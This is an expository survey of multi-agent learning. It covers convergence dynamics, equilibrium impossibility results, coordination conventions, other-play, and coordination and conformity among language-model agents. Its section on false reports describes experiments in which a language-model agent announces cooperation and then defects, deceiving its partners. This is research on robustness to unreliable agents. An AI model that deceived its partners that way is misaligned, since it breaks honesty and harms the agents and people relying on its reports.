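Buşoniu and colleagues describe a simple fix for the circling in matching pennies, called "win or learn fast". Each agent takes small steps while it is winning and large steps while it is losing. In this game, an agent is winning if its average payoff is above 0, the amount it would earn at the equilibrium.

Let x and y be the agents' distances from equal odds, so that x = a − 1/2 and y = b − 1/2. Agent 1's average payoff is 4xy. With step sizes δ₁ and δ₂, x changes at the rate 4δ₁y and y at the rate −4δ₂x, so the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate

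8xy(δ₁ − δ₂)

When xy is positive, agent 1 is winning and takes the smaller steps, so the rate is negative. When xy is negative, agent 1 is losing and takes the larger steps, so the rate is negative again. The agents therefore spiral inwards. In the experiments that Buşoniu and colleagues cite, the larger step was two to four times the smaller one. With a factor of four and very small steps, the distance halves every quarter lap.

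The proof of convergence covers only two agents with two actions each, and requires learning steps that shrink towards zero. A version for larger problems compares an agent's current policy with its average past policy to determine whether it is winning, but this version isn't guaranteed to converge. The rule also doesn't help in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it changes only how fast the agents reach defection. Identical cleaning robots win and lose together, so they keep making identical changes.

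### Q-learning and quantal response equilibrium

The Q-learners described earlier estimate the values of actions instead of computing slopes, but under Boltzmann exploration their average behaviour follows an equation of a similar kind. Take a game with one state, slow learning, and updates that reach every action equally often. Each estimate then moves towards the action's current average payoff uᵢ at the rate α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Substituting this into the exploration rule gives, for the probability xᵢ of action i,

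dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − α xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ)

where ū is the agent's average payoff across its actions, α is the learning rate, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the agent's actions.

The first term is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, apart from the constant α/τ. It originally described a large population in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less. The second term comes from exploration. It raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Real Q-learners follow the full equation only roughly, because they update only the value of the action they just took.

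The agents stop changing when the two terms cancel. This happens when xᵢ is proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ) for every agent, which game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. Better actions are then more likely, but no action is certain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from defecting is always 1 higher than from cooperating, so at a temperature of 1 each agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. At a temperature of 0.1 it cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds.

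Exploration can also stop the circling. In matching pennies, the exploration term pulls both agents back towards equal odds. Near the equilibrium, each lap reduces their distance from it to a fraction e^(−2πτ) of what it was, or about 53% at a temperature τ of 0.1. Buşoniu and colleagues report an analysis of this kind in which Q-learners reached a coordinated equilibrium in some games, at some settings, and cycled in others.

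Too much exploration can prevent agents from breaking a tie. At an exploration temperature of 0.5, two cleaning robots that start out slightly different end up in different wings, one going left 99.7% of the time and the other going right 98% of the time. Above 1.25, any difference between them fades, and both keep choosing almost at random. A temperature that makes learning settle in one game can therefore prevent coordination in another, so a designer has to check it against the actual payoffs.

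### Limits on reaching a Nash equilibrium

Win-or-learn-fast and exploration each repair particular games, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no rule in a very broad class works in every game. The class consists of smooth, continuous-time learning rules that are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. To work in a game, a rule must return the group to the equilibrium after any small disturbance. The result holds even if the games considered are all nearly identical and each has exactly one equilibrium.

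One of their proofs uses three agents in a ring, each with two actions. Each agent wants to choose differently from the next one, and the only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal odds. A small change to agent 3's payoffs moves agent 1's equilibrium probability, say from 50% to 52%, and leaves the other two at 50%. Agent 1 can't see agent 3's payoffs, so it can't tell which of these games it is playing. A learning rule that stays at the equilibrium of every such game must therefore keep agent 1 at 50%, 52% or any nearby probability whenever the others are at 50%. This means agent 1 never corrects its own move away from equilibrium, and the same argument applies to agents 2 and 3.

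A group can recover from every small disturbance only if at least one agent counteracts its own displacement. The agents' reactions to their own displacements add up to the sum of the rates at which disturbances grow, and that sum must be negative if all disturbances shrink. Here it is zero. It is also zero for gradient learning in the cleaning-robot game, because robot 1's slope, 3 − 5b, doesn't depend on its own probability, a. The robots' average probability approaches 3/5 at the same rate as the gap between their probabilities grows.

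The theorem makes no assumption about how intelligent or rational the agents are, so they can't get around it by reasoning better from the same information. Win-or-learn-fast falls outside the theorem because its step size jumps. Q-learners with a fixed temperature can settle, but usually near a Nash equilibrium rather than at one. In the three-agent ring they settle only if the temperature is above 1/4, although any positive temperature is enough in matching pennies. Larger networks raise further, similar problems. Hart and Mas-Colell also list families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach an equilibrium, including two-agent games of pure competition. Language-model agents might also get around the theorem by telling one another what they want, provided they are truthful.

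*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) extends the impossibility result to players with quantum strategies. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more positive result for equilibria in which nobody randomises. No simple uncoupled rule reaches such an equilibrium in every game that has one, but some simple rule does so in all but a tiny fraction of these games if there are enough agents. The fraction refers to all possible games of a given size, and real systems aren't a random sample of those.

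*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules and presents a game in which no continuous process, even one that can use all the payoffs, converges to precisely the set of Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains how narrow this result is. The game has two agents with three actions each, and its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. The result also relies on a demanding definition of convergence, which requires every equilibrium to be a resting point and a single measure of progress to fall everywhere else and take the same value on all connected equilibria.

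Some processes converge without those conditions. For example, a process can pick an equilibrium and move everyone straight towards it. But computing a single step of this process would reveal the direction of the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so computing the step must be about as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that any process that converges in every game and has steps that are quick to compute would also imply a fast method for finding equilibria. The conjecture is open, partly because such a process might take an exponential number of steps.

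In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found a related obstacle when strategies are continuous quantities, such as the parameters of a neural network. They studied local equilibria, in which no agent can gain, to a first approximation, by slightly changing its own strategy. In one of their games, two agents each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the local equilibria form a closed loop plus one separate point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can keep all these equilibria fixed and also draw every starting point stably towards the set. The difficulty is like that of pulling a rubber disc onto its own rim without moving the rim or tearing the disc.

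Small changes to the payoffs remove the coincidences in the game that Milionis and colleagues used, but not the obstacle created by the loop. The theorem covers gradient methods with momentum and several other refinements, but not methods that use randomness or that move toward one selected equilibrium. Since neural networks normally train on random samples of data, the theorem doesn't directly describe their training.

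### How hard equilibria are to find

Even when an equilibrium exists and nothing prevents convergence, finding it may take too long. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two agents. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and "complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has ruled it out. Learning is a form of computation, so if no algorithm finds equilibria quickly in all large games, no group of learners does either, however capable they are. This limit concerns the hardest games of each size, and small games like those in the tables above are easy to solve.

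Approximation is possible but still crude. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for two-agent games. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, it finds strategies from which neither agent could gain more than about 0.31 by switching, compared with the previous record of 1/3. On that scale, defecting from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gains exactly 1/3, so mutual cooperation would have counted as an approximate equilibrium under the earlier guarantee.

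More precise estimates of the difficulty rest on stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) studies games in which only the number of agents choosing each strategy matters. It shows that finding fairly accurate equilibria takes more than polynomial time if a standard PPAD problem needs exponential time. That assumption is related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, so it looks less secure. PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on either assumption. A proof that P = NP would make equilibria easy to compute, but that question was still open when Fortnow (2026) wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* in November.

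### What no-regret learning guarantees

In every game, a no-regret learner's average regret per round falls towards zero, whatever the other agents do. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the agent's whole history and what the agent did earn, with the other agents' actions held fixed. One such method, regret matching, chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned than the agent did, and ignores actions that would have earned less.

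A stronger version measures, for each pair of actions, how much the agent would have gained by always playing the second in place of the first. If all the agents drive this kind of regret to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents act on signals that may be related, like drivers at a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring its signal. For the cleaning robots, a coin toss that sends one robot left and the other right is a correlated equilibrium, and gives each robot 2.5 on average. Uncoupled learning rules can reach this set, so the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell doesn't extend to correlated equilibria.

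The guarantee doesn't ensure a good outcome, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the random one that gives the robots 1.2 each. It also applies only to joint actions averaged over time, so agents in matching pennies may circle forever even though that average matches the equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues cite a proof that no-regret learning can simulate any computer program, which suggests that there is no general shortcut for predicting where it will lead.

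Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) point out in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that the no-regret requirement leads to constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 2 per round, or 200 in total. Regret is calculated as if the partner would have kept cooperating, so constant defection is counted as earning 3 per round, or 300. But the partner would have defected from round two onwards, so the agent would have earned 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 102 in total. Opponent-shaping methods correct this error by including the agent's influence on what its partners learn.

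### Whether equilibrium is the right goal

Shoham and colleagues object to treating convergence to an equilibrium as a goal in its own right. They argue mainly that an agent among other learners is also a teacher, and they use this game to illustrate the point.

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row goes down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row agent earns 1 more by going down, whatever the column agent does. If it always goes down, an attentive column agent learns to go left, and the row agent earns 2 and the column agent 1. If the row agent instead keeps going up, which is not its best response, the column agent learns to go right, and both do better, earning 3 and 2. A test that checked only for convergence to the one-round equilibrium would rate the worse result higher.

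They also point to rock-paper-scissors tournaments. An entrant who plays the equilibrium, choosing each throw with equal odds, wins half its matches on average and can't take advantage of a predictable opponent. The winner of a 2005 tournament with 495 entrants said he tried to read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues still see some use for equilibria, and expect them to be more informative when the game is simple and the same players repeat it many times.

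Another complaint is that most results concern the behaviour agents converge to, not the payoffs they earn. Fictitious play, in which each cleaning robot counts how often the other has gone left and plays a best response to that frequency, can produce an extreme case. Two robots that start alike and break ties alike always go to the same wing. Both switch to the right when the frequency of left rises above 3/5 and back to the left when it falls below. The frequencies converge to the random equilibrium, but the robots collide in every round and earn nothing. Measuring regret would show the problem, since a robot that always went left would have earned 1.2 per round against the same partner's moves. Language-model agents that share a model and read the same record of past work could fall into this pattern if they respond to the record in the same way.

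Shoham and colleagues want researchers to state which of five questions they are asking. The first three are how learning can be used to compute equilibria, how well it describes the behavior of people and animals, and which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. The other two concern design: how to build a team of controllers that work together, and how to build one agent that earns a high reward among others. They see little role for equilibrium analysis in designing a team, because its members have no freedom to depart from the algorithm they are given. Equilibrium matters more when agents keep learning separately in use, because if each one responds to its own reward, it may drift away from any arrangement that isn't an equilibrium.

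Published replies mostly disputed the scope of the argument. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) argued that game theory can usefully frame only part of the subject. In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) agreed with much of the critique but found the field's central concerns rather narrow compared with the variety of work Shoham and colleagues had identified.

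Buşoniu and colleagues share the doubt about equilibria, because the link between reaching an equilibrium in each state and doing well in the whole task is unclear. But they defend stability, because a stable agent is easier to analyse and gives the other agents a steadier problem to learn. A stable agent is also easier to test. In matching pennies, an agent whose strategy circles might strongly favour heads when tested, then favour tails just as strongly half a cycle later.

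## Getting agents to choose the same equilibrium

When several equilibria are equally good, as for the two robots approaching the obstacle, the payoffs don't determine which one to play. The remedies therefore add something else, such as a rule, a message or a shared signal.

### Conventions, roles and taking turns

Buşoniu and colleagues build a convention from an ordering of the agents and an ordering of the actions, both known to every agent. Suppose robot 1 comes before robot 2, the actions are ordered left, right, straight, and the joint actions left-left and right-right are tied for best. Robot 1 picks the one in which its own action comes earliest, so it goes left. Robot 2 knows both orderings, works out what robot 1 will do, and goes left too. If robot 2 still faced a tie, it would break it using the ordering of its own actions. The robots exchange no messages, and the same two orderings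 settle ties in every state, even those the designer never considered.

A role removes some of an agent's options before the agent chooses. If robot 1's role rules out going right, left-left is the only remaining joint action worth 10. Robot 2 has to know about the role, because otherwise right-right looks just as good as left-left. But a fixed role can remove an action the robot needs later, such as going right when a wall blocks the left side.

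If the agents can communicate, they need only an order in which to choose. Robot 1 breaks the tie arbitrarily, say by going right, and announces its choice. Robot 2 then goes right as well. In a larger group, each agent chooses after receiving the earlier announcements, so the last must wait for all the others.

All three devices also work for the cleaning robots, which rank the equilibria differently. If robot 1 announces that it will go left, robot 2 does best by going right, and robot 1 then gains nothing by switching. The robot that announces first gets the higher payoff, but if the robots take turns announcing first, each averages 2.5.

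### Learning to break ties together

Designers can also let the agents learn which joint action to take. Ordinary independent learning works badly here, as the obstacle game shows. Against a partner that moves at random, robot 1 averages 1.7 by going left and −1.7 by going right, and robot 2 averages the reverse. Robot 1 therefore first learns to go left and robot 2 to go right, which breaks the formation and earns 0. Either one could then earn 10 by switching alone, but if both switch in the same round, they collide and get −10.

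Exploration makes good joint actions look worse than they are. Lyu and Amato (2020) point out in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and an exploration rate of 10%, this happens in 65% of rounds. An agent that plays its part in the best joint action therefore often gets a poor reward because another agent is exploring. As a result, independent learners may get stuck in a poor equilibrium that they could leave only by all changing at once.

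Distributed Q-learning, one of the methods in the 2008 survey, deals with this by making agents optimistic. Each agent keeps values for its own actions only, and these values can rise but never fall:

Qᵢ(x, uᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(x, uᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(x′, u′) }

An entry therefore records the best result that the action has ever led to. The agent changes its policy only when its highest entry in that state rises. Suppose the robots' first success is to go right together. Because they share the reward, both entries for "right" rise from 0 to 10 in the same round, and both robots adopt that action. If they later go left together, their entries for "left" also reach 10, but neither robot's highest entry has risen, so both keep "right" as their policy.

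The method provably reaches an optimal joint policy if all entries start at zero, rewards are positive and the environment is deterministic. It fails when rewards are partly random. If an action usually ends badly but once earned 12 by luck, the agents will value it at 12 forever. Lyu and Amato describe a compromise called hysteretic Q-learning, in which entries fall more slowly than they rise. With a learning rate of 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, a result 20 below the current estimate lowers it by 0.2 instead of 2. A partner's experiments therefore lower the agent's estimates less, but the agent still somewhat overvalues lucky actions.

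Joint action learners estimate the value of every joint action and count how often each partner has taken each of its actions. In the simplest version, an agent takes the action with the highest average value given those counts. Suppose each robot has seen the other go left six times and right four times. Robot 1 expects 6 from going left and −2 from going right, so it goes left. Robot 2 expects 2 from going left and 4 from going right, so it goes right, and the formation breaks. After two or three such rounds, robot 2 has seen robot 1 go left often enough that it switches to left, and both keep going left. The method requires each agent to observe the others' actions, and its tables grow quickly, since ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

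The frequency maximum Q-value heuristic needs much less storage. It raises an action's value according to how often that action has produced its best reward:

Q̃(u) = Q(u) + ν × (share of trials of u that gave its best reward) × (best reward from u)

The agent uses these adjusted values in Boltzmann exploration, and the weight ν sets the size of the bonus. Suppose robot 1 has gone right ten times, earning 10 three times and −2 on average. With ν = 1, the adjusted value is −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1. This makes going right look worth trying, and each further success raises the bonus for both robots. The heuristic is designed for single-state games and assumes that any variation in reward comes from the other agents, so random rewards mislead it just as they mislead distributed Q-learning.

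Optimal adaptive learning has the strongest guarantee. In each state, the agents construct a virtual game in which every optimal joint action has a payoff of 1 and every other joint action has a payoff of 0. In the obstacle game, left-left and right-right would each have a payoff of 1. The agents then favour the optimal actions they have taken recently, so once they coordinate by chance, they tend to repeat that joint action until they settle on it. The method provably leads to an optimal joint policy in every fully cooperative stochastic game, and in 2008 Buşoniu and colleagues knew of no other algorithm that did. However, each agent has to estimate a model of the whole game and models of all the other agents.

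These algorithms all assume that the agents measure the state exactly. If two agents measure the same state differently, they may update their tables differently and lose the consistency that coordination depends on. Buşoniu and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange measurements or parts of their tables to limit this problem.

### Shared signals and correlated equilibrium

Agents can also break a tie by following a signal they all observe. The cleaning robots could use the coin toss mentioned earlier. On heads, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, and on tails they swap. Each robot then averages 2.5, compared with 1.2 when they randomise separately.

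Nobody has to enforce the result of the toss, because each robot earns more by following it as long as the other does. After heads, robot 1 goes to the left wing. Robot 2 would prefer that wing too, but it earns 2 by following the signal and 0 by ignoring it, while robot 1 earns 3 by following it and 0 by ignoring it. After tails, the robots' positions are reversed. The arrangement is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

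The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it lands heads with probability p, robot 1 averages a payoff of 2 + p and robot 2 averages 3 − p. Their total welfare is 5 for any p, so the robots' owners could settle a dispute over the left wing by bargaining over p.

Any event that both robots observe, such as whether the current minute is odd or even, can replace the coin, so they don't need to send messages. But each robot must be able to identify itself as robot 1 or robot 2. If both act as robot 1, they will follow the same instruction and collide every time. Ezaki and colleagues' nine identical agents had a similar difficulty. They could act differently when they saw different random numbers, but not when they all saw the same one.

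The agents also need to agree in advance on the signal and how to read it. The same requirement limits algorithms that calculate an equilibrium in every state, such as Nash Q-learning. Each agent keeps a copy of every other agent's values and solves the resulting game, and the copies stay identical only if every agent's solver picks the same equilibrium. Buşoniu and colleagues report that the proof of convergence covers two special cases: either every state has an equilibrium that gives all agents their highest possible return, or every state has one in which an agent that deviates loses while the others gain. The cleaning robots fit neither case, so they would need an outside rule for choosing an equilibrium. A version that uses correlated equilibria has the same problem.

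### Partners that trained separately

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention that agents trained separately don't share. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The aim is zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with a new partner on the first attempt.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) settle on one of the nine and earn 1 together. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, in which case they earn nothing. If both strangers instead pick one of the nine at random, each can expect only 1/9, or about 0.11. The sensible choice is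 the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can tell apart from the rest.

Other-play gets agents to find such choices by themselves. In every training episode, the software randomly relabels the game for each agent in ways that leave the rules intact. In a card game, one agent's red might be the other's blue. A convention such as "always choose red" then no longer works, so the agents learn strategies that succeed under any labelling. Hu and colleagues prove that if labels carry no information, designers can do no better than to all use other-play, and no designer gains by being the only one to depart from it.

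Other-play was tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints, and the best possible score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another run took this as an instruction to play its second card. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely lowered the score with training partners. An additional training task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

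Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 cases and lower in three. The sample is small and the players were not experts, but the gap is large.

Other-play requires the designer to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes this requirement, using only standard training with a larger reward for randomness. In its three-action example, matching on A or on B gives a reward of 2, a mismatch between A and B gives −2, and any pair that includes C gives 1. Separate self-play runs end on A or B, so agents from different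 runs average 0 when paired, although they would get 1 if they all chose C.

Forkel and colleagues prove that if the reward for randomness is above some finite level, learning leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that policy treats equivalent actions alike. The proof assumes exact, continuous learning with a separate parameter for each choice. In the three-action game, the required level lies between 1.0 and 1.2. The trained agents still act partly at random, but when they switch to their most likely action, they choose C. The same effect was a drawback for the cleaning robots, because too much exploration kept them from settling on different wings. It is useful here because the designer wants to prevent agents from breaking a tie privately.

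In Hanabi, this simple method beat all the earlier specialised algorithms in cross-play between training runs. It does poorly in Yokai, a cooperative game of memory and inference, where enough randomness to make all runs agree also makes the agents play very badly.

Cross-play tests might overstate how well agents cope with real strangers, because the paired agents usually run the same code and differ only in the random numbers used in training. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated separate engineering teams by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. Among the rest, pairs from the same version scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different versions scored 4.85. The small gap is reassuring for other-play, though the study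 covered only one game and all the versions were variations on one learning algorithm.

Even perfect other-play can't help when nothing distinguishes the options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five, but each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently. Agents trained with other-play alone match one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see which card its partner is attending to, as measured by which part of the image most affects the partner's neural network. Over seven steps, the agents' attention converges on one card, and agents from separate runs then match 82% of the time.

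The result depends on shuffled labels, the view of the partner's attention, and training that directs attention to objects that matter for the task. Removing any one of these brought cross-play back to chance. In effect, the agents announce their choices without an agreed speaking order, so they need a communication channel. The method also improved cross-play in a foraging task, from 0.23 with ordinary training to 0.45, and more modestly in a cooking game where the agents could see each other's surroundings only part of the time.

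All these methods assume that the partner was trained in a similar way. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them. An agent joining an established group should instead learn the group's convention, just as a driver in a new country should drive on the side of the road that others use.

### Language models without communication

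Language models have labels with shared meanings, which other-play deliberately removes. People use these meanings to coordinate without talking. When asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. Options that stand out in this way are called focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. The score measured how likely two respondents were to choose the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, the seven open-weight models in the main comparison matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

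More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Asking for the option with the most cultural relevance to humans worked better, and the models then matched or outperformed people. A focal point depends on what the other party finds obvious, so an agent may need information about its partner more than it needs additional reasoning.

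Copies of one model should find the same things obvious, and Sinishaw and colleagues tested how much this helps them coordinate in about 53,000 games. In the two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. The number of available actions, from two to ten, made little difference. But in a game where both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, close to the worst possible result. Copies would get such a score if each kept choosing the action it preferred.

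Larger groups did much worse. In games with four to six agents in two teams, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13, where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best outcome. Two models reached that score, and both fell below 0 when Sinishaw and colleagues added a third action. An agent in a team has to predict how all the others will split between the actions, rather than what a single partner will choose. The researchers left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether the strongest models have the same weakness.

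### Conventions that arise in populations

Agents that meet repeatedly may develop a convention that nobody designed. Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that populations of language models settled on shared names without central direction when agents met in pairs and tried to name the same option. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) describes how a population could favour one name even when its agents, tested alone, showed no preference, because small effects built up through interaction and memory. It also describes how groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents that had agreed on one name sometimes abandoned it spontaneously because the pull towards the other was so strong.

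Critics had suggested that the models were merely reproducing a well-known experiment from their training data. According to the reply, a group following a fixed script would have ignored agents placed there to promote a different name, but such committed minorities did overturn conventions. This is good evidence against a fixed script, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the models had learned from their training data how such games usually unfold, including how committed minorities affect them.

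*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in which De Marzo and colleagues tested much larger groups. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models tested nevertheless tended to adopt the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until all the agents agreed.

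The researchers call the strength of this tendency the majority force, and they found that it follows the same mathematics as the alignment of atoms in a magnet. The force becomes too weak to produce agreement in groups larger than about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reported 20 simulations with groups of 50, in which some models always reached full agreement and others never did.

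These limits apply to models that are old by late-2026 standards, and more capable models generally sustained agreement in larger groups. The experiment also showed every agent all the others' choices, which agents in a large network would rarely see. It found that the models follow a visible majority, which is enough to settle which side to pass on but would be harmful if the majority were wrong. De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful collective state through conformity alone.

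### False reports and hidden messages

In a stag hunt, agents have to trust their partners to take part, and messages can build that trust. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play this game. Each model received 10 if all four hunted the stag, 3 if it hunted a hare, and 0 if it hunted the stag but any other model did not. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile for an agent that sees a more than 30% chance of all three others joining. Before each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word. An earlier study of the same game had found that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, all four models hunted the stag in 77% of rounds.

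The researchers then made one agent always broadcast "stag" and hunt a hare. Success required all four agents to hunt the stag, so the success rate had to drop to 0% whatever the others did. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good after the first betrayal and, as a group, earned 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying and earned 0.45.

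When the unreliable agent defected only half the time, giving up on the stag was no longer the best response for the group. The other three would have averaged 5 per round if they had always hunted the stag, compared with 3 if they had always hunted hares. But their share of stag choices fell to 48% by the fifth round. Because some agents stopped cooperating while others carried on, the three averaged 2.37, less than they would have earned if they had all followed either policy.

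Hidden messages seemed to do as much damage as false ones. When each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages and knew this, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When the same messages were hidden but the prompts didn't mention it, all four did so in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that knowing that information is missing causes the failure, rather than the missing information itself. But the second set of prompts also left out the number of players, so the comparison changes two things at once. Those prompts raised group success from 70% to 100% even when every agent saw every message, so the wording clearly mattered apart from any restriction.

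*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) examined an easier hunt, which needed only three of the five agents to succeed. All five ran the same model and chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. For some agents, the simulator reversed every choice, and the reversed choice was both what the others saw and what counted in the hunt. The group succeeded in 97% of rounds with one such agent and in 12% with four.

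Most of this fall follows arithmetically from reversing the agents' choices. If all five choose the stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two are left and the hunt fails, however well the agents reasoned. With four reversed agents, 78% of rounds would still have met the threshold if the original choices had counted. Liu and colleagues did not test false reports separately from reversed actions, so the experiment can't measure how much damage false reports do by themselves. The unaffected agents did respond to what they saw, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all the choices they saw were for the stag than when none were.

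They may not have responded enough. In this game, hunting a hare always gave a reward of 2, but when four of the five agents were reversed, the remaining one averaged only 1.44 per turn. One unreliable agent did little harm when the hunt needed three of five agents, but a constant defector made success impossible when the hunt needed all four. A designer who can't guarantee honest reports may therefore gain more from a task that tolerates a few failures than from agents that are better at detecting lies.

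## Making cooperation pay over repeated encounters

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, so a convention or a shared signal can't sustain mutual cooperation. If the same agents meet repeatedly, each can make its future behaviour depend on how the other behaves now. An agent that defects can then lose more in later rounds than it gains now, so cooperation can become a best response without any change to the payoffs of a round.

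### When the threat of retaliation is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability γ, and both agents play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either agent defects and then defecting in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2γ + 2γ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − γ). If it defects now, it earns 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

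2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so the chance of another round must be at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, cooperating earns 20 and defecting earns 12. At γ = 0.4, cooperating earns 3.33 and defecting earns 3.67. A learning agent's discount factor works the same way as the chance of another round, so this threat can't keep a very impatient agent cooperating, however long the game lasts.

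Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Like grim trigger, it sustains cooperation when γ is at least 1/2. The two strategies differ mainly after a mistake. One accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger agents, while between two tit-for-tat agents it sets off alternating retaliation, which earns each an average of 1.5. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) notes that more forgiving variants can do better because they stop this retaliation.

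Retaliation also deters defection only if agents can see what their partners did and don't know which round is the last. If both know that round 100 is the last, they will defect then because no later round remains in which to retaliate. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, nothing deters them in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The folk theorem

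The folk theorem extends this result to repeated games in general. If the agents are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome, provided that some pattern of joint actions produces those payoffs and every agent gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1 per round. The theorem got its name because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

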